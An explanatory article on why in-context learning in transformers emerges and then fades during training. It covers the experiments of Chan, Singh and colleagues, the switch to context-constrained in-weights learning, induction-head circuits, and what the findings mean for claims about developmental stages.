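# In-context learning that appears and then fades: order reversals in transformer training and claims about developmental stages

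## What is in-context learning, and why would its loss matter for a theory of stages?

In-context learning (ICL) is the use of examples in a model's input to solve a task, with no change to the model's weights. Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, can do this. They can also answer without examples by using associations stored in their weights during training, which is called in-weights learning (IWL). Some transformers rely on ICL early in training and later stop doing so, even as their performance on the training task keeps improving. This loss is relevant to the common claim that neural networks pass through stages in a fixed order during training.

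### Transformers and their training

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model, and images and labels in many experiments on ICL. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which contain attention heads. For each position in the sequence, an attention head computes how much weight to give every position (in a language model, only the current and earlier ones), then combines information from them in those proportions. The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), has eight heads side by side in each layer, so that different heads can attend to different places. Heads in the second layer work on the output of the first. When several heads depend on one another in this way to do one job, researchers call them a circuit.

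The weights start out as random numbers. At each training step, the model receives a batch of sequences and makes predictions. For most language models, the task is to predict the next token from the ones before it, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. The loss measures how bad the predictions were. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer, averaged over the batch. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of nine tenths gives about 0.11. The training algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

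A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, which researchers can load later to test the model as it was at that step. In *PolyPythias* (2025), by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, for example, each language-model run lasts 143,000 steps, with a little over two million tokens per step, and saves 154 checkpoints: one before training starts, ten between steps 1 and 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. Neighbouring late checkpoints are therefore about two billion tokens apart. If two abilities appear between the same two checkpoints, nobody can tell from the saved copies which came first.

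The seed is the number used to start the random-number generator. It fixes the model's initial weights and, often, the order of the training data. Changing the seed and nothing else gives a second run of the same experiment. Van der Wal and colleagues have ten seeds for each of five model sizes, and they warn that conclusions from a single run can mislead. This matters a good deal for claims about the order of stages, because a single run will always show some order.

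### Two ways to answer the same question

Suppose a model is trained on sequences of handwritten characters and number labels. Call two of the characters X and Y. X is always labelled 23 during training, and Y is always labelled 24. One sequence contains X with its label, Y with its label, and then X alone, and the model has to predict the missing label. The final X is the query, and the two labelled pairs before it are the context.

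The model can get this right in two ways. It can find the earlier X in the context and copy the label next to it, which is ICL. Or it can learn over many training steps that X goes with 23 and give that answer whatever the context contains, which is IWL. Both produce 23, so a low training loss is compatible with either, and a falling loss is not evidence that the model still uses the same method as before.

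To separate the two, researchers change the labels in the context. If the context now pairs X with 24 and Y with 23, a model that copies from the context answers 24, and a model that relies on its weights still answers 23. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives this example, but the sequences in its experiments have eight labelled pairs before the query. The sequences in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) have two pairs and a query, as above.

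A test set of this kind is called an evaluator. Its sequences are built so that the answer scored as correct comes from only one strategy, or from one strategy rather than a competing one. The swapped sequence is one evaluator, and two others come from Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. To test ICL, they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the two kinds of character in each sequence, so labels memorized in the weights could not help. To test IWL, they kept the trained labels but left the query's character out of the context, so the model could not copy its label from there.

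| What the model sees | Answer by ICL | Answer by IWL |
|---|---|---|
| Labels as in training: X 23, Y 24, X ? | 23 | 23 |
| Labels swapped: X 24, Y 23, X ? | 24 | 23 |
| New labels: X 0, Y 1, X ? | 0 | 23, which is not among the options |
| Query absent from context: P 7, Q 8, X ? | no example to copy | 23 |

ICL and IWL are less cleanly divided than they appear in the table, and different mechanisms can produce the same measured answer. Singh and colleagues (2023) point out that ICL can draw partly on information in the weights, and that behaviour that looks like IWL may still use the context crudely, for instance by favouring labels that appear in it.

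ICL also has a second meaning in the literature. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the few-shot sense, in which the model receives a few worked examples of a task and continues, from a broader one, in which a language model predicts tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start because it has more context. The paper measures the broader sense by subtracting the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th. A model could in principle change on one measure and hardly at all on the other. The character-and-label experiments use the few-shot sense.

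### The induction head

The best-studied mechanism a network might use to copy a label from its context is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier match to the current token and copies what followed it. It depends on a second head in an earlier layer.

When a transformer processes the sequence X, 23, Y, 24, X, a "previous-token" head in the first layer copies information from each token into the position after it. The position that holds 23 then also carries a record that X came just before. In the second layer, the induction head at the final X attends to that position because the record there matches X, and raises the probability of 23 as the output.

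This procedure doesn't depend on what X and 23 are, so if the labels are swapped, the same two steps yield 24. This distinguishes the induction head from a stored table of associations and lets it work on sequences unlike any in training. The procedure needs two layers because the second head searches for records that the first head has to write beforehand. In the experiments, the match has to be approximate because different people's drawings of the same character are not identical. Olsson and colleagues allow for this with a "fuzzy" version, in which the earlier token only has to be similar to the present one.

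Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend back to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, and its output must make that token more probable. They rate their evidence on how much of ICL in general comes from such heads as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but largely correlational for large ones. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) also treat the heads as particularly important for ICL, which they describe as acquiring and applying new associations solely from the input.

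### What a stage claim says

A stage claim holds that development passes through qualitatively different states in a fixed order. If an ability grows smoothly from nothing to its full strength, "early stage" and "late stage" only label parts of a continuous curve. If the states are distinct but come in a different order each time, they do not form a developmental sequence.

The idea is most familiar from Jean Piaget's account of how children's thinking develops. Winstanley (2022) explains in *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages* that, in this account, the stages come in a fixed order and no child can skip one. Researchers also apply the idea to neural networks. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) divide the training of a small language model into stages using a measure of the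 complexity of its solution. On their account, the model first predicts each token from the one before it, then uses common short phrases, and then builds the induction circuit, in which the previous-token heads form before the induction heads.

Other claims about stages concern different tasks. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025), a model has to work out what a potion does to a stone, and it learns this from coarse to fine. It first narrows its answer to the four stones that the potion can produce, then learns to choose correctly among them. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) uses training sentences from an artificial grammar with a tree of rules. The loss falls in steps, which the paper links to the model's use of larger and larger parts of the tree.

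In all of these sequences the model gains something and then adds to it, or at least they are easy to read that way. A loss fits this pattern less easily. In Hoogland and colleagues' account, the language model moves from statistics stored in its weights towards a circuit that uses the context, so a model that later replaced ICL with IWL would seem to be moving backwards.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a field that studies how a model's mechanisms form during training, and which circuits they compete with and replace. Kendiukhov hopes developers could watch for the precursors of unsafe behaviour and step in before it forms. A precursor is a useful warning only if the behaviour follows it fairly regularly. And if abilities can disappear, a model that passes a test at one checkpoint may fail it at the next.

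### Onset and dominance

"Which came first?" can refer to the order of onset, in which abilities or strategies first become measurable, or the order of dominance, in which they come to determine the model's output. A strategy can be present for a long time without determining the output.

*Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* recounts a study by the psychologist Robert Siegler in which five-year-olds used eight different strategies to solve small addition problems. Each child had a dominant strategy but also used others. Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structure and Change*, similarly separate the period in which a mental process emerges from the period in which it is dominant.

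The evaluators make the distinction fairly precise for transformers. The new-label test and the absent-query test each show whether one strategy is available at a given checkpoint. The swapped-label test puts the two strategies in conflict to show which one dominates. Singh and colleagues (2025) value it because it identifies the dominant strategy even when both are present in some form.

Suppose that in one training run, ICL rises above chance at step 2,000 and IWL at step 5,000. When tested on swapped labels, the model copies from the context until about step 40,000 and relies on its weights after that. In a second run with a different seed, IWL rises above chance at step 1,000 and everything else stays the same. The order of onset differs between the runs, but in both, ICL dominates the output first and IWL later. These results would refute a fixed order of onset but are consistent with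 a fixed order of dominance.

Onset is also the harder of the two to measure. In the tests of Chan and colleagues, guessing scores 1 in 2 on the ICL evaluator, where only two labels count, and usually 1 in 1,600 on the IWL evaluator, where any label might be correct. An IWL accuracy of 1 per cent is therefore sixteen times chance, while an ICL accuracy of 51 per cent could easily be noise. The difference between the tests alone may make weak IWL detectable sooner than equally weak ICL.

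### The question in two forms

A lost ability would refute the claim that training follows a fixed order if the claim is also that each stage keeps what earlier stages achieved, or that ICL is the final stage. A model that acquires ICL and later answers from its weights instead would contradict either version.

The loss could also be the next step in the order. A caterpillar's body does not survive into the butterfly, but this is not evidence against stages in a butterfly's life. If ICL faded at the same point in the sequence in every run, the order would still be fixed, with one more stage. On this reading, evidence against a fixed order would come from seeds, tasks or data orderings under which the strategies take over in a different order, or under which one of them never takes over. But a theorist who adds a stage after the fact whenever something disappears can accommodate any run, which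 makes the claim too easy to save.

Before 2023, researchers generally assumed that ICL would persist once it had emerged. As Singh and colleagues described the assumption in 2023, a model that has acquired ICL will keep it as long as its training loss continues to fall. They saw the same assumption behind "overtraining", in which developers train a small model on far more data than the usual formulas recommend, to get good performance from a model that is cheap to run. Chan and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that some of their models lost an early bias towards ICL and moved towards IWL. But they stopped training after about 500,000 steps, and only much longer runs showed that ICL could fade even when it was enough to solve the whole training task.

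## What did the first experiments on fading in-context learning find?

The first signs of fading appeared in a 2022 study by Chan and colleagues, who wanted to know why language models acquire ICL when nobody trains them for it directly. In earlier work on learning from a few examples, researchers gave the items new labels in every training sequence, so a network had to read the examples to do well. But most words in ordinary text keep roughly the same meaning, so Chan and colleagues suspected that ICL came from other properties of natural data. One is burstiness, the tendency of items to appear in clusters. For example, a rare word that occurs once in an article will probably occur again a few lines later.

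### Data that favour in-context learning

Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by hand by 20 people. Each character is a class with a fixed label, and a training sequence contains eight labelled drawings followed by the query.

In a bursty sequence, three of the eight labelled drawings belong to the query's class. Another three belong to a second class, so the model cannot succeed by choosing the most common label. In a non-bursty sequence, the eight drawings are picked at random from the whole collection, and usually none of them belong to the query's class.

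A higher share of bursty sequences produced more ICL and less IWL, and so did a larger number of classes. With 90 per cent bursty sequences, ICL improved as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which Chan and colleagues reached by counting rotated and mirrored characters as separate classes. More variety among the drawings in a class also helped. This surprised them, because variety makes the task harder, but it held back IWL more than ICL. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one element at a time, never scored above chance on the ICL test after training on the same data as the transformers.

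Over 500,000 training steps, ICL rose and then declined in some runs with a smaller share of bursty sequences, but it did not decline in the runs with the most bursty data. ICL declined because non-bursty sequences usually contain nothing for the model to copy, so the model cannot get them right through ICL alone, and training keeps strengthening IWL.

### A hundred times more training

Singh and colleagues (2023) made every training sequence bursty, so ICL alone could solve the whole task. They also trained for much longer, running most experiments for 50 million steps. Their standard model had 12 layers and a width of 64, meaning it represented each position in the sequence as 64 numbers. They used 1,600 classes with 20 drawings each.

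A training sequence might contain three drawings of a character X with the label 23, three of a character Y with the label 24 and one drawing each of two other characters, in shuffled order, with another drawing of X as the query. The model can reach the answer, 23, by copying the label from the sequence or by memorizing the label for X during training. Memorizing the labels is feasible because each step uses 32 sequences, so over 50 million steps each of the 32,000 drawings serves as the query about 50,000 times. Whole sequences almost never repeat, since more than 10<sup>27</sup> are possible.

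Singh and colleagues told the strategies apart with the same two tests that Chan and colleagues had used. They tested in-context learning (ICL) by assigning random new labels, and in-weights learning (IWL) by leaving the query's class out of the context.

Accuracy on the ICL test rose until some time after step 500,000, then gradually fell. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and accuracy on the IWL test rose slowly.

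The model's accuracy on the training task did not reveal the change, because it was 100 per cent. The loss can keep falling even at perfect accuracy. For example, raising the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the loss on a sequence about tenfold without changing the answer.

The decline was probably gradual in part because of the training schedule. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, rose for the first 4,000 steps and then fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the step number. By step 50 million it was below 1 per cent of its maximum, so late steps moved the weights much less than early ones. A different schedule could well produce a steeper or shallower curve from the same underlying change.

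Singh and colleagues ran each experiment with two seeds and saw no qualitative difference between them. Two matching runs make it unlikely that fading is a rare accident, but they are weak evidence that it always happens. If one run in five kept its in-context learning, both runs would still show fading 64 per cent of the time.

### What the in-weights test misses

The slow rise on the IWL test is harder to interpret than the fall on the ICL test, because the correct label is always in the context during training but not in the IWL test. A model that had stored in its weights that X goes with 23 could still fail the IWL test if it had also learned to choose only among the labels in the context. The IWL test is therefore out-of-distribution, meaning that its sequences differ in kind from those in training.

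To check for this, Singh and colleagues added the correct label, 23, to the context but placed it beside the wrong drawing, so the models still couldn't copy it from a matching one. The models did better on this version than on the standard IWL test and began to improve sooner, so the standard test had underestimated how much they had stored in their weights. Singh and colleagues (2025) later found that the strategy left after ICL fades is a hybrid of ICL and IWL.

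The same set of extra experiments included the swapped-label test, which puts the two strategies in conflict. For these shorter runs, a separate image network with fixed weights first turned the drawings into lists of numbers. With 12,800 classes, the models eventually answered from the context on more than half of the swapped sequences, and that share later fell. With 1,600 classes, the share rose but stayed below half, so ICL appeared and then declined in these runs without ever dominating the output when the strategies disagreed. The ordinary ICL test cannot show whether ICL dominates, because it removes the competing answer. The swapped-label test also showed the fading earlier.

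### Depth and width

Adding layers did not stop ICL from fading, though one might expect a larger model to have room for both strategies. Singh and colleagues found that ICL declined at a similar rate in models of different depths, and that depth had no consistent effect on how high ICL peaked or when. Their 18-layer model had a lower peak than their 12-layer one.

Width mattered more, with wider models reaching higher peaks and losing ICL more slowly. This could mean that extra width makes a model better at ICL, or that ICL and IWL interfere with each other less in a wider model. To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues trained models on data that only one strategy could solve. Extra width consistently helped the models trained to use IWL, but it did not consistently help those trained to use ICL.

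Wider models kept ICL for longer in the mixed task, although the preceding result alone might suggest that they would switch to IWL sooner. This fits the idea that the two strategies compete for space inside a narrow model. The evidence for competition is indirect, because the experiment varied the amount of space but did not observe how the circuits used it. Theories of fading also have to explain why a temporary solution forms in the first place.

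### More drawings or more classes

More training data can also slow the fading of ICL, depending on what is added. When Singh and colleagues raised the number of classes, ICL peaked higher and declined more slowly. Raising the number of drawings per class from 10 to 15 to 20 also produced a higher peak, but ICL then declined more steeply.

One comparison used two datasets of 256,000 drawings each, one with 12,800 classes of 20 drawings and the other with 1,600 classes of 160. ICL peaked higher and faded more slowly on the dataset with more classes, so variety within a class helps ICL only up to a point.

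Singh and colleagues suggest that the number of classes matters because it determines how often the model sees each one. With eight times as many classes, each appears an eighth as often, so the model has fewer chances to store its label. ICL does not need those repetitions because it works the same way on common and rare classes. On this explanation, adding classes delays the shift to IWL without removing its cause. ICL did still fade at 12,800 classes, but only after more training.

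Natural language has many rare words and a few very common ones, so Singh and colleagues also tried uneven class frequencies. They used a Zipf distribution, which makes the probability of a class proportional to 1/*x*<sup>α</sup>, where *x* is its rank from most to least common. A larger α makes the distribution more uneven. With 1,600 classes, the most common one has a probability of 1 in 1,600 when α is 0, about 13 per cent when α is 1 and about 61 per cent when α is 2.

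| Zipf exponent | What happened to ICL |
|---|---|
| 0 (all classes equally common) | Rose, peaked and faded, as in the main experiment |
| 1 (close to natural language) | Peaked much later, then declined slowly |
| 2 (a few classes dominate) | Never emerged |

Chan and colleagues had found that a model had both abilities after 500,000 steps only at exponent 1, where it used IWL for common classes and could still use ICL for new ones. The longer runs suggest that this combination may also be temporary. At exponent 2, a model can get most queries right by memorizing a handful of labels, and it develops IWL without an ICL phase. This matters for any claim about a fixed order because changing only the class frequencies removed one of the supposed stages.

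### Classes made from language-model tokens

The experiments so far used handwriting, and the image-processing part of the model was learning at the same time as the transformer. Singh and colleagues therefore built a second kind of dataset from LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with related uses tend to have similar embeddings. The researchers grouped these embeddings into 3,200 classes of five tokens each. One class contained tokens for Britain, England, Madrid, Spanish and *Espagne*. They made two datasets this way from each of four LLaMA models.

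In-context learning rose and then fell on all eight datasets. The peaks were lower than with handwriting, and both the rise and the decline took fewer steps. The lower peaks fit the earlier results, since these datasets have only 16,000 items, compared with 32,000 drawings in the handwriting data. The items were also fixed lists of numbers, so the model did not have to learn to recognize them first.

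ICL was less reliable here. Singh and colleagues report that it faded wherever it emerged, but with one random initialization it did not emerge at all. In that case, changing the initial weights removed the ICL phase. These results therefore support the claim that ICL fades if it appears, but not the stronger claim that every run goes through an ICL phase and then leaves it.

The datasets make the experiment slightly more like language, but the models still label a single item using eight labelled examples and never read sentences. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models. They suggest that the many rare words and uneven frequencies of natural text may explain why nobody had reported fading in those models.

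### Penalizing large weights

The one change that seemed to stop the fading was L2 regularization. This adds a penalty to the loss equal to a small constant times the sum of the squared weights:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of squared weights)

If two solutions predict equally well, the regularization penalty favours the one with smaller weights. Singh and colleagues tried it because fading looks like grokking in reverse. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns a general rule, and regularization can help bring about that change. In fading, the model moves from a method that works on new labels to stored answers.

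As Singh and colleagues increased λ, the decline of ICL became shallower and then disappeared. In some of these runs, accuracy on the IWL test rose slightly and then fell, so IWL was the temporary strategy. They conclude that the ICL solution has smaller weights than the IWL solution. The reversal matters for the question of order because a term in the loss determined which strategy lasted, while the architecture and training data stayed the same.

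With λ above 0.0001, the penalty was so strong that it interfered with learning in general. ICL faded again, but IWL accuracy stayed at zero, so a falling ICL curve is not enough to show that a model has switched to IWL.

In these experiments, "persistent" means only that ICL did not decline within the steps that Singh and colleagues ran. The most bursty runs of Chan and colleagues also showed no decline at 500,000 steps, but ICL faded when training ran a hundred times longer. Regularization may stop the fading or may just postpone it beyond step 50 million.

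Singh and colleagues then penalized the weights in one part of the model at a time. ICL still faded when they penalized only the attention layers, but it persisted better when they penalized the MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately) or the image-processing network. Earlier research had found that transformers store much of what they memorize in MLP layers, so a penalty there would make IWL harder to learn while having little effect on the attention heads that copy labels.

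This fits the idea that ICL fades because IWL displaces it. But fading does not require MLP layers, because Singh and colleagues (2025) later reproduced it in two-layer, attention-only transformers.

### The same pattern in a different task

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, looked for fading beyond the task of eight labelled drawings and a query, using a task with no images. The task can be pictured as a globe with five cities, where every point on the surface takes the label of its nearest city. The model sees 30 labelled points, six for each city, but not the cities themselves, and has to label one more point.

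If every context has its own random arrangement of cities, the model has nothing to memorize. Dragutinović and colleagues therefore trained only on a fixed set of *m* arrangements, where *m* is the task diversity, or the number of distinct tasks in the training data. They tested for ICL on new random arrangements. A model that works out the labels from the 30 points should do as well on these as on the training arrangements, while a model that has memorized the *m* arrangements should do worse.

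Their model was much smaller than the one in the 2023 experiments, with one attention layer followed by an MLP.

| Fixed arrangements in training (*m*) | Performance on new arrangements |
|---|---|
| 2 | Poor from the start |
| 4, 8 or 16 | Improved, then declined |
| 512 or 2,048 | Improved and was more persistent |

In a longer run with 16 arrangements, accuracy on new arrangements peaked and then fell, while accuracy on the 16 familiar ones kept improving. Dragutinović and colleagues also compared the weights at the ICL peak with those at the end of training. At the peak, the attention weights looked much like a solution they had derived mathematically, in which nearby labelled points count more towards the answer than distant ones. By the end, the weights no longer resembled it. This is stronger evidence that the model changed its method than test scores alone, although they found the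 final weights hard to interpret because the attention layer and the MLP may work together.

The final strategy is called in-weights learning (IWL), but it can't be a simple lookup from the query to a label, because the same point may belong to different cities in different arrangements. Even a model that has memorized all 16 arrangements needs the context to tell which one applies. The ability to label points under an unfamiliar arrangement fades, but the model must still use the context to some extent.

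The replication is not fully independent, since Saxe and Singh also worked on the 2023 paper. It uses a different task, type of data and model size, and it reproduces the earlier findings that more variety in training makes ICL last longer and that some training data produces no ICL phase at all. With only two arrangements to learn, the model seems to have memorized them straight away.

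## What takes over when in-context learning fades?

A model that has lost its in-context learning (ICL) can still depend on the context. Singh and colleagues (2025) found that their models ended up with a hybrid strategy, which they call context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). The model looks at the labels in the context and picks the one that its weights associate with the query. This works only if the correct label appears in the context, but that label can be paired with any drawing.

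The 2023 experiments had already provided some evidence of this. Models did better on the in-weights test when the correct label was in the context, even though it was beside the wrong drawing. For the 2025 study, the researchers reproduced the fading in a much smaller transformer to examine which attention heads were responsible.

### A small model and four tests

The transformer has two layers with eight attention heads each, a width of 64 and no MLPs. It is trained on the 12,800-class version of Omniglot, with 20 drawings per class. A fixed image network processes the drawings first.

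Every training sequence is bursty and consists of two labelled drawings and the query, so either copying or memorizing can solve it.

Suppose again that X has the label 23 in training and Y has 24, and that two other characters, P and Q, have 7 and 8. The query is X in every row below.

| Evaluator | Context | Answer by ICL | Answer by CIWL | Answer by pure in-weights learning (IWL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
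| None (training data) | X 23, Y 24 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| ICL | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | A guess between 0 and 1 | 23, which is not among the options |
| IWL | P 7, Q 8 | No example to copy | A guess between 7 and 8 | 23 |
| CIWL | P 23, Q 8 | No example to copy | 23 | 23 |
| Flip | X 24, Y 23 | 24 | 23 | 23 |

A model that uses pure IWL would pass both the CIWL test and the IWL test, so a model shows CIWL when it passes the CIWL test but fails the IWL test. The Flip evaluator is the swapped-label test under another name. It counts 24 as correct, so a score of 1 means that ICL determines the output and a score of 0 means that CIWL does.

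For most of these tests, Singh and colleagues compared only the probabilities the model gave to the two labels in the context. Guessing then scores 50 per cent on the ICL, CIWL and Flip tests, which removes much of the difficulty of comparing a two-way choice with a choice among 1,600 labels. The IWL test can't work this way because the correct label is not in the context, so the model has to pick from all 12,800 labels and guessing scores about 0.008 per cent.

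### What the model keeps and what it loses

ICL appeared early and dominated the output for a time, then CIWL replaced it. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences (roughly steps 94,000 to 625,000), when the model scored above chance on both the ICL and CIWL tests. The Flip score meanwhile fell from its early peak, passed 50 per cent when the strategies were about equally strong, and ended at zero.

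Pure IWL barely developed. In a run sixteen times as long as the main one, accuracy on the IWL test reached only 0.08 per cent. That is ten times chance, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the result could be noise.

They did find a weak in-weights mechanism by switching off every attention head, which left only the direct route from the query to the output. The model could no longer use the context, yet it still gave the correct label a higher probability than the other context label on 62.5 per cent of the CIWL sequences. This route contributes little to the full model's accuracy, which fell only from 98.7 to 96.7 per cent when they removed the route and kept the heads.

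So the final model still uses the labels in the context, but no longer uses how they are paired with drawings. At the peak of ICL, if the context contains a drawing of character X with a new label, 0, the model can give another drawing of X the same label. By the end of training it can't, although it answers almost perfectly when characters have the labels it learned.

### The same second layer with a different first layer

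Most of the change from ICL to CIWL happens in the first layer. In the ICL circuit, first-layer heads attend to the previous position, so each label's position contains information about the drawing before it. Induction heads in the second layer then match the query against this information.

Later in training, the first-layer heads switch from attending to the previous position to attending to their own. The position that holds the label 23 then carries information about 23, regardless of which drawing comes before it. The second-layer heads still compare the query with the contents of the label positions and copy a label forward, but the comparison now depends on an association stored in the weights.

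Singh and colleagues suspect that the first-layer heads learn to turn each label into something like a typical drawing of its class. The second layer could then make the same comparison as before. With the swapped context X 24, Y 23, an early model holds a record of X at the position of 24, so it outputs 24. A late model would hold something like a typical X at the position of 23, so it would output 23. The researchers could not confirm this directly, partly because the heads seem to store many associations on top of one another.

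The evidence that the second layer stays the same is stronger. For every checkpoint, Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer and the output weights with those from the end of training. After an initial flat period, the modified checkpoints behaved much like the originals, including the rise and fall of ICL. So a second layer from a model that no longer relies on ICL can still do its part of ICL if the first layer comes from the right point in training.

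They also did the reverse, keeping the first layer from one checkpoint and taking the second layer from later ones. The model still behaved roughly as it had at the checkpoint that supplied the first layer. The two experiments are much stronger evidence that the change is in the first layer than a picture of the attention patterns would be, because the researchers changed the weights and observed what the model did.

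A further test identified three of the first-layer heads as the main source of previous-token information in one run. Removing them from checkpoints near the peak of ICL reduced the ICL score to chance.

### What the second layer needs from the first

At each position in the input, an attention head computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It compares the current position's query with the key at each available position to determine where to attend, then retrieves information from the values at those positions. This query is different from the query drawing, which is the last item in the input.

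Singh and colleagues checked which of these lists depend on the first layer by removing its contribution to one kind at a time. They tested the model from the end of training on the CIWL sequences, where guessing scores 50 per cent.

| Where the first layer's contribution was missing | Accuracy on the CIWL test |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98.7% |
| Direct route to the output | 98.5% |
| Second-layer queries | 95.4% |
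| Second-layer values | 59.3% |
| Second-layer keys | 57.5% |

The large drops fit the proposed circuit. The keys and values that matter come from the label positions, where the first-layer heads act, while the query comes from the last position. The direct route has little effect because the second-layer heads do the copying. Singh and colleagues confirmed the copying by leaving one second-layer head active and setting its attention to the two labels by hand. The output followed the attention almost exactly.

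These figures show what this trained model depends on, but CIWL does not require two layers. A one-layer transformer trained on the same data learned CIWL just as well, with heads that attended directly from the query to the correct label. The one-layer model never developed ICL, as expected, since an induction circuit needs two layers.

The dependence on the first layer thus comes from how the two-layer model solved the task. It resembles the dependence in an induction circuit, which led Singh and colleagues to look for shared parts. Late in training, the name "induction head" fits the second-layer heads poorly. Their weights would still work in an induction circuit, but on swapped sequences they now attend to the label that ICL would not predict. They would probably no longer meet the behavioural definition of Olsson and colleagues.

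It is less clear how the heads store so many associations. The task has 12,800 classes, but the second layer has only eight heads, each working with eight numbers per position. Averaged over sequences, the heads attend similarly, and none gives the correct label much more than 80 per cent of its attention. On individual sequences, they attend differently. Sharpening one head's attention improved its answers when it worked alone, but often made the whole model slightly worse. Singh and colleagues read this as preliminary evidence of superposition, in which a network stores more items than it has dimensions by letting the items overlap.

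### How the later strategy helps the earlier one

Competition in the first layer can explain why ICL declines, since a head that attends to the current position has less attention left for the previous one. It doesn't explain why ICL appears. Singh and colleagues argue that the two strategies also cooperate, because training for one can improve parts that the other uses. They call this mix of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

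Their first evidence came from data that only ICL could solve. They gave the classes new labels in every sequence but kept the labels consistent within it, so memorizing labels from earlier sequences would not help. Training stalled on this data, although one might expect ICL to develop faster when there is no alternative. In slides for a talk on the work, Singh and colleagues note that the loss stayed near log(2), or about 0.69, which is the loss of a model that has learned to choose one of the two labels in the context but guesses between them.

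They then gave the model the second layer and output weights from the end of an ordinary run, when CIWL was dominant, and held them fixed. On the same ICL-only data, the rest of the network now learned ICL quickly. An induction circuit gives little benefit until both layers work, so supplying one layer makes the other much easier to learn.

In this experiment, the second layer from the ordinary run might have been useful only because an earlier ICL phase had shaped it. To rule this out, the researchers trained a model from scratch on CIWL sequences, in which the query's class never appears in the context, so there is nothing for ICL to copy. They then repeated the test with second layers taken from different points in this run.

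Second layers taken from between about 9.8 million and 31.5 million training sequences made it possible to learn ICL, but earlier and later ones did not. The early ones had presumably not developed enough, and Singh and colleagues think the late ones had become too specialized for CIWL. In the ordinary run, the second layer stayed useful to the end, perhaps because both strategies continued to help on the training data.

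The result shows that CIWL training alone can produce parts that ICL can use. It is weaker evidence about an ordinary run, where ICL was already measurable at about 3 million sequences, well before second layers from the CIWL-only run became useful. The two datasets differ, so their timings are not strictly comparable, but it seems more likely that both strategies shape the second layer together from early on than that CIWL builds it first and ICL uses it later.

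CIWL also helps ICL only before CIWL is complete. After that, ICL fails to appear on ordinary training data. Singh and colleagues argue that ICL appears temporarily only if it reduces the loss, its circuit lies close to the path towards CIWL, and CIWL develops more slowly than ICL.

They tested two other explanations. One was that the model has to pass through ICL to reach CIWL. They blocked ICL by preventing the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training, and CIWL still developed with similar timing. This is fairly direct evidence that ICL is not a necessary step for this model and task.

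The other explanation was that the random initial weights happened to contain most of an ICL circuit. Singh and colleagues repeated a run from the same initial weights but disabled the three first-layer heads that had supplied the previous-token information. ICL appeared a little later and faded more slowly, so other heads must have supplied that information instead. This makes a lucky set of initial heads an unlikely cause, at least in the run they examined.

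### A race between two products

Singh and colleagues put these ideas into a mathematical model with four vectors, or lists of numbers, called **a**, **b**, **c** and **d**. Each starts at random and has a fixed target, written here as **A**, **B**, **C** and **D**. Two quantities measure how far each strategy is from being learned:

M₁ = ‖**A**⊗**B**⊗**C** − **a**⊗**b**⊗**c**‖² (ICL)

M₂ = ‖**D**⊗**B**⊗**C** − **d**⊗**b**⊗**c**‖² (CIWL)

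The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the next. With 20 numbers in each of **a**, **b** and **c**, this gives 8,000 products. The double bars with the small 2 stand for the sum of squared differences between the target products and the current ones. If any of the three vectors is zero, all the products are zero, so a strategy works only when all its parts are present.

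The vectors **b** and **c** appear in both strategies and stand for the shared second layer. The first-layer behaviour is represented by **a** for ICL, where heads attend to the previous token, and by **d** for CIWL, where they attend to themselves. Training adjusts all four vectors at once. The loss is

loss = (M₁ + μ) × M₂ + α‖**a**⊗**d**‖²

Because the loss multiplies the two errors, learning either strategy perfectly would bring it to zero if μ were zero. The offset μ makes CIWL the better final solution. If μ is 0.1 and M₂ equals 1 when **d** is zero, a model with perfect ICL and no CIWL has a loss of (0 + 0.1) × 1 = 0.1, while a model with perfect CIWL and no ICL has a loss of 0.

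The last term represents competition for the first layer. It is zero only if **a** or **d** is zero, so it penalizes keeping both. The number α sets the size of the penalty, and Singh and colleagues set it to 0.1. They also made **d** 160 numbers long and **a** only 20. Longer vectors take longer to learn in this model, so CIWL is the slower strategy.

In the simulation, **a**, **b** and **c** approach their targets first, and M₁ falls close to zero. The bracket in the loss is then only about 0.1, so improving **d** reduces the loss only slightly. But **d** keeps growing, helped by the shared **b** and **c** already being close to their targets. As **d** grows, the competition term pushes **a** down and M₁ rises again, which makes the bracket larger and speeds up the learning of **d**. Meanwhile, M₂ falls, so the accuracy of **a** matters less and less to the loss, and **a** eventually returns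 to zero.

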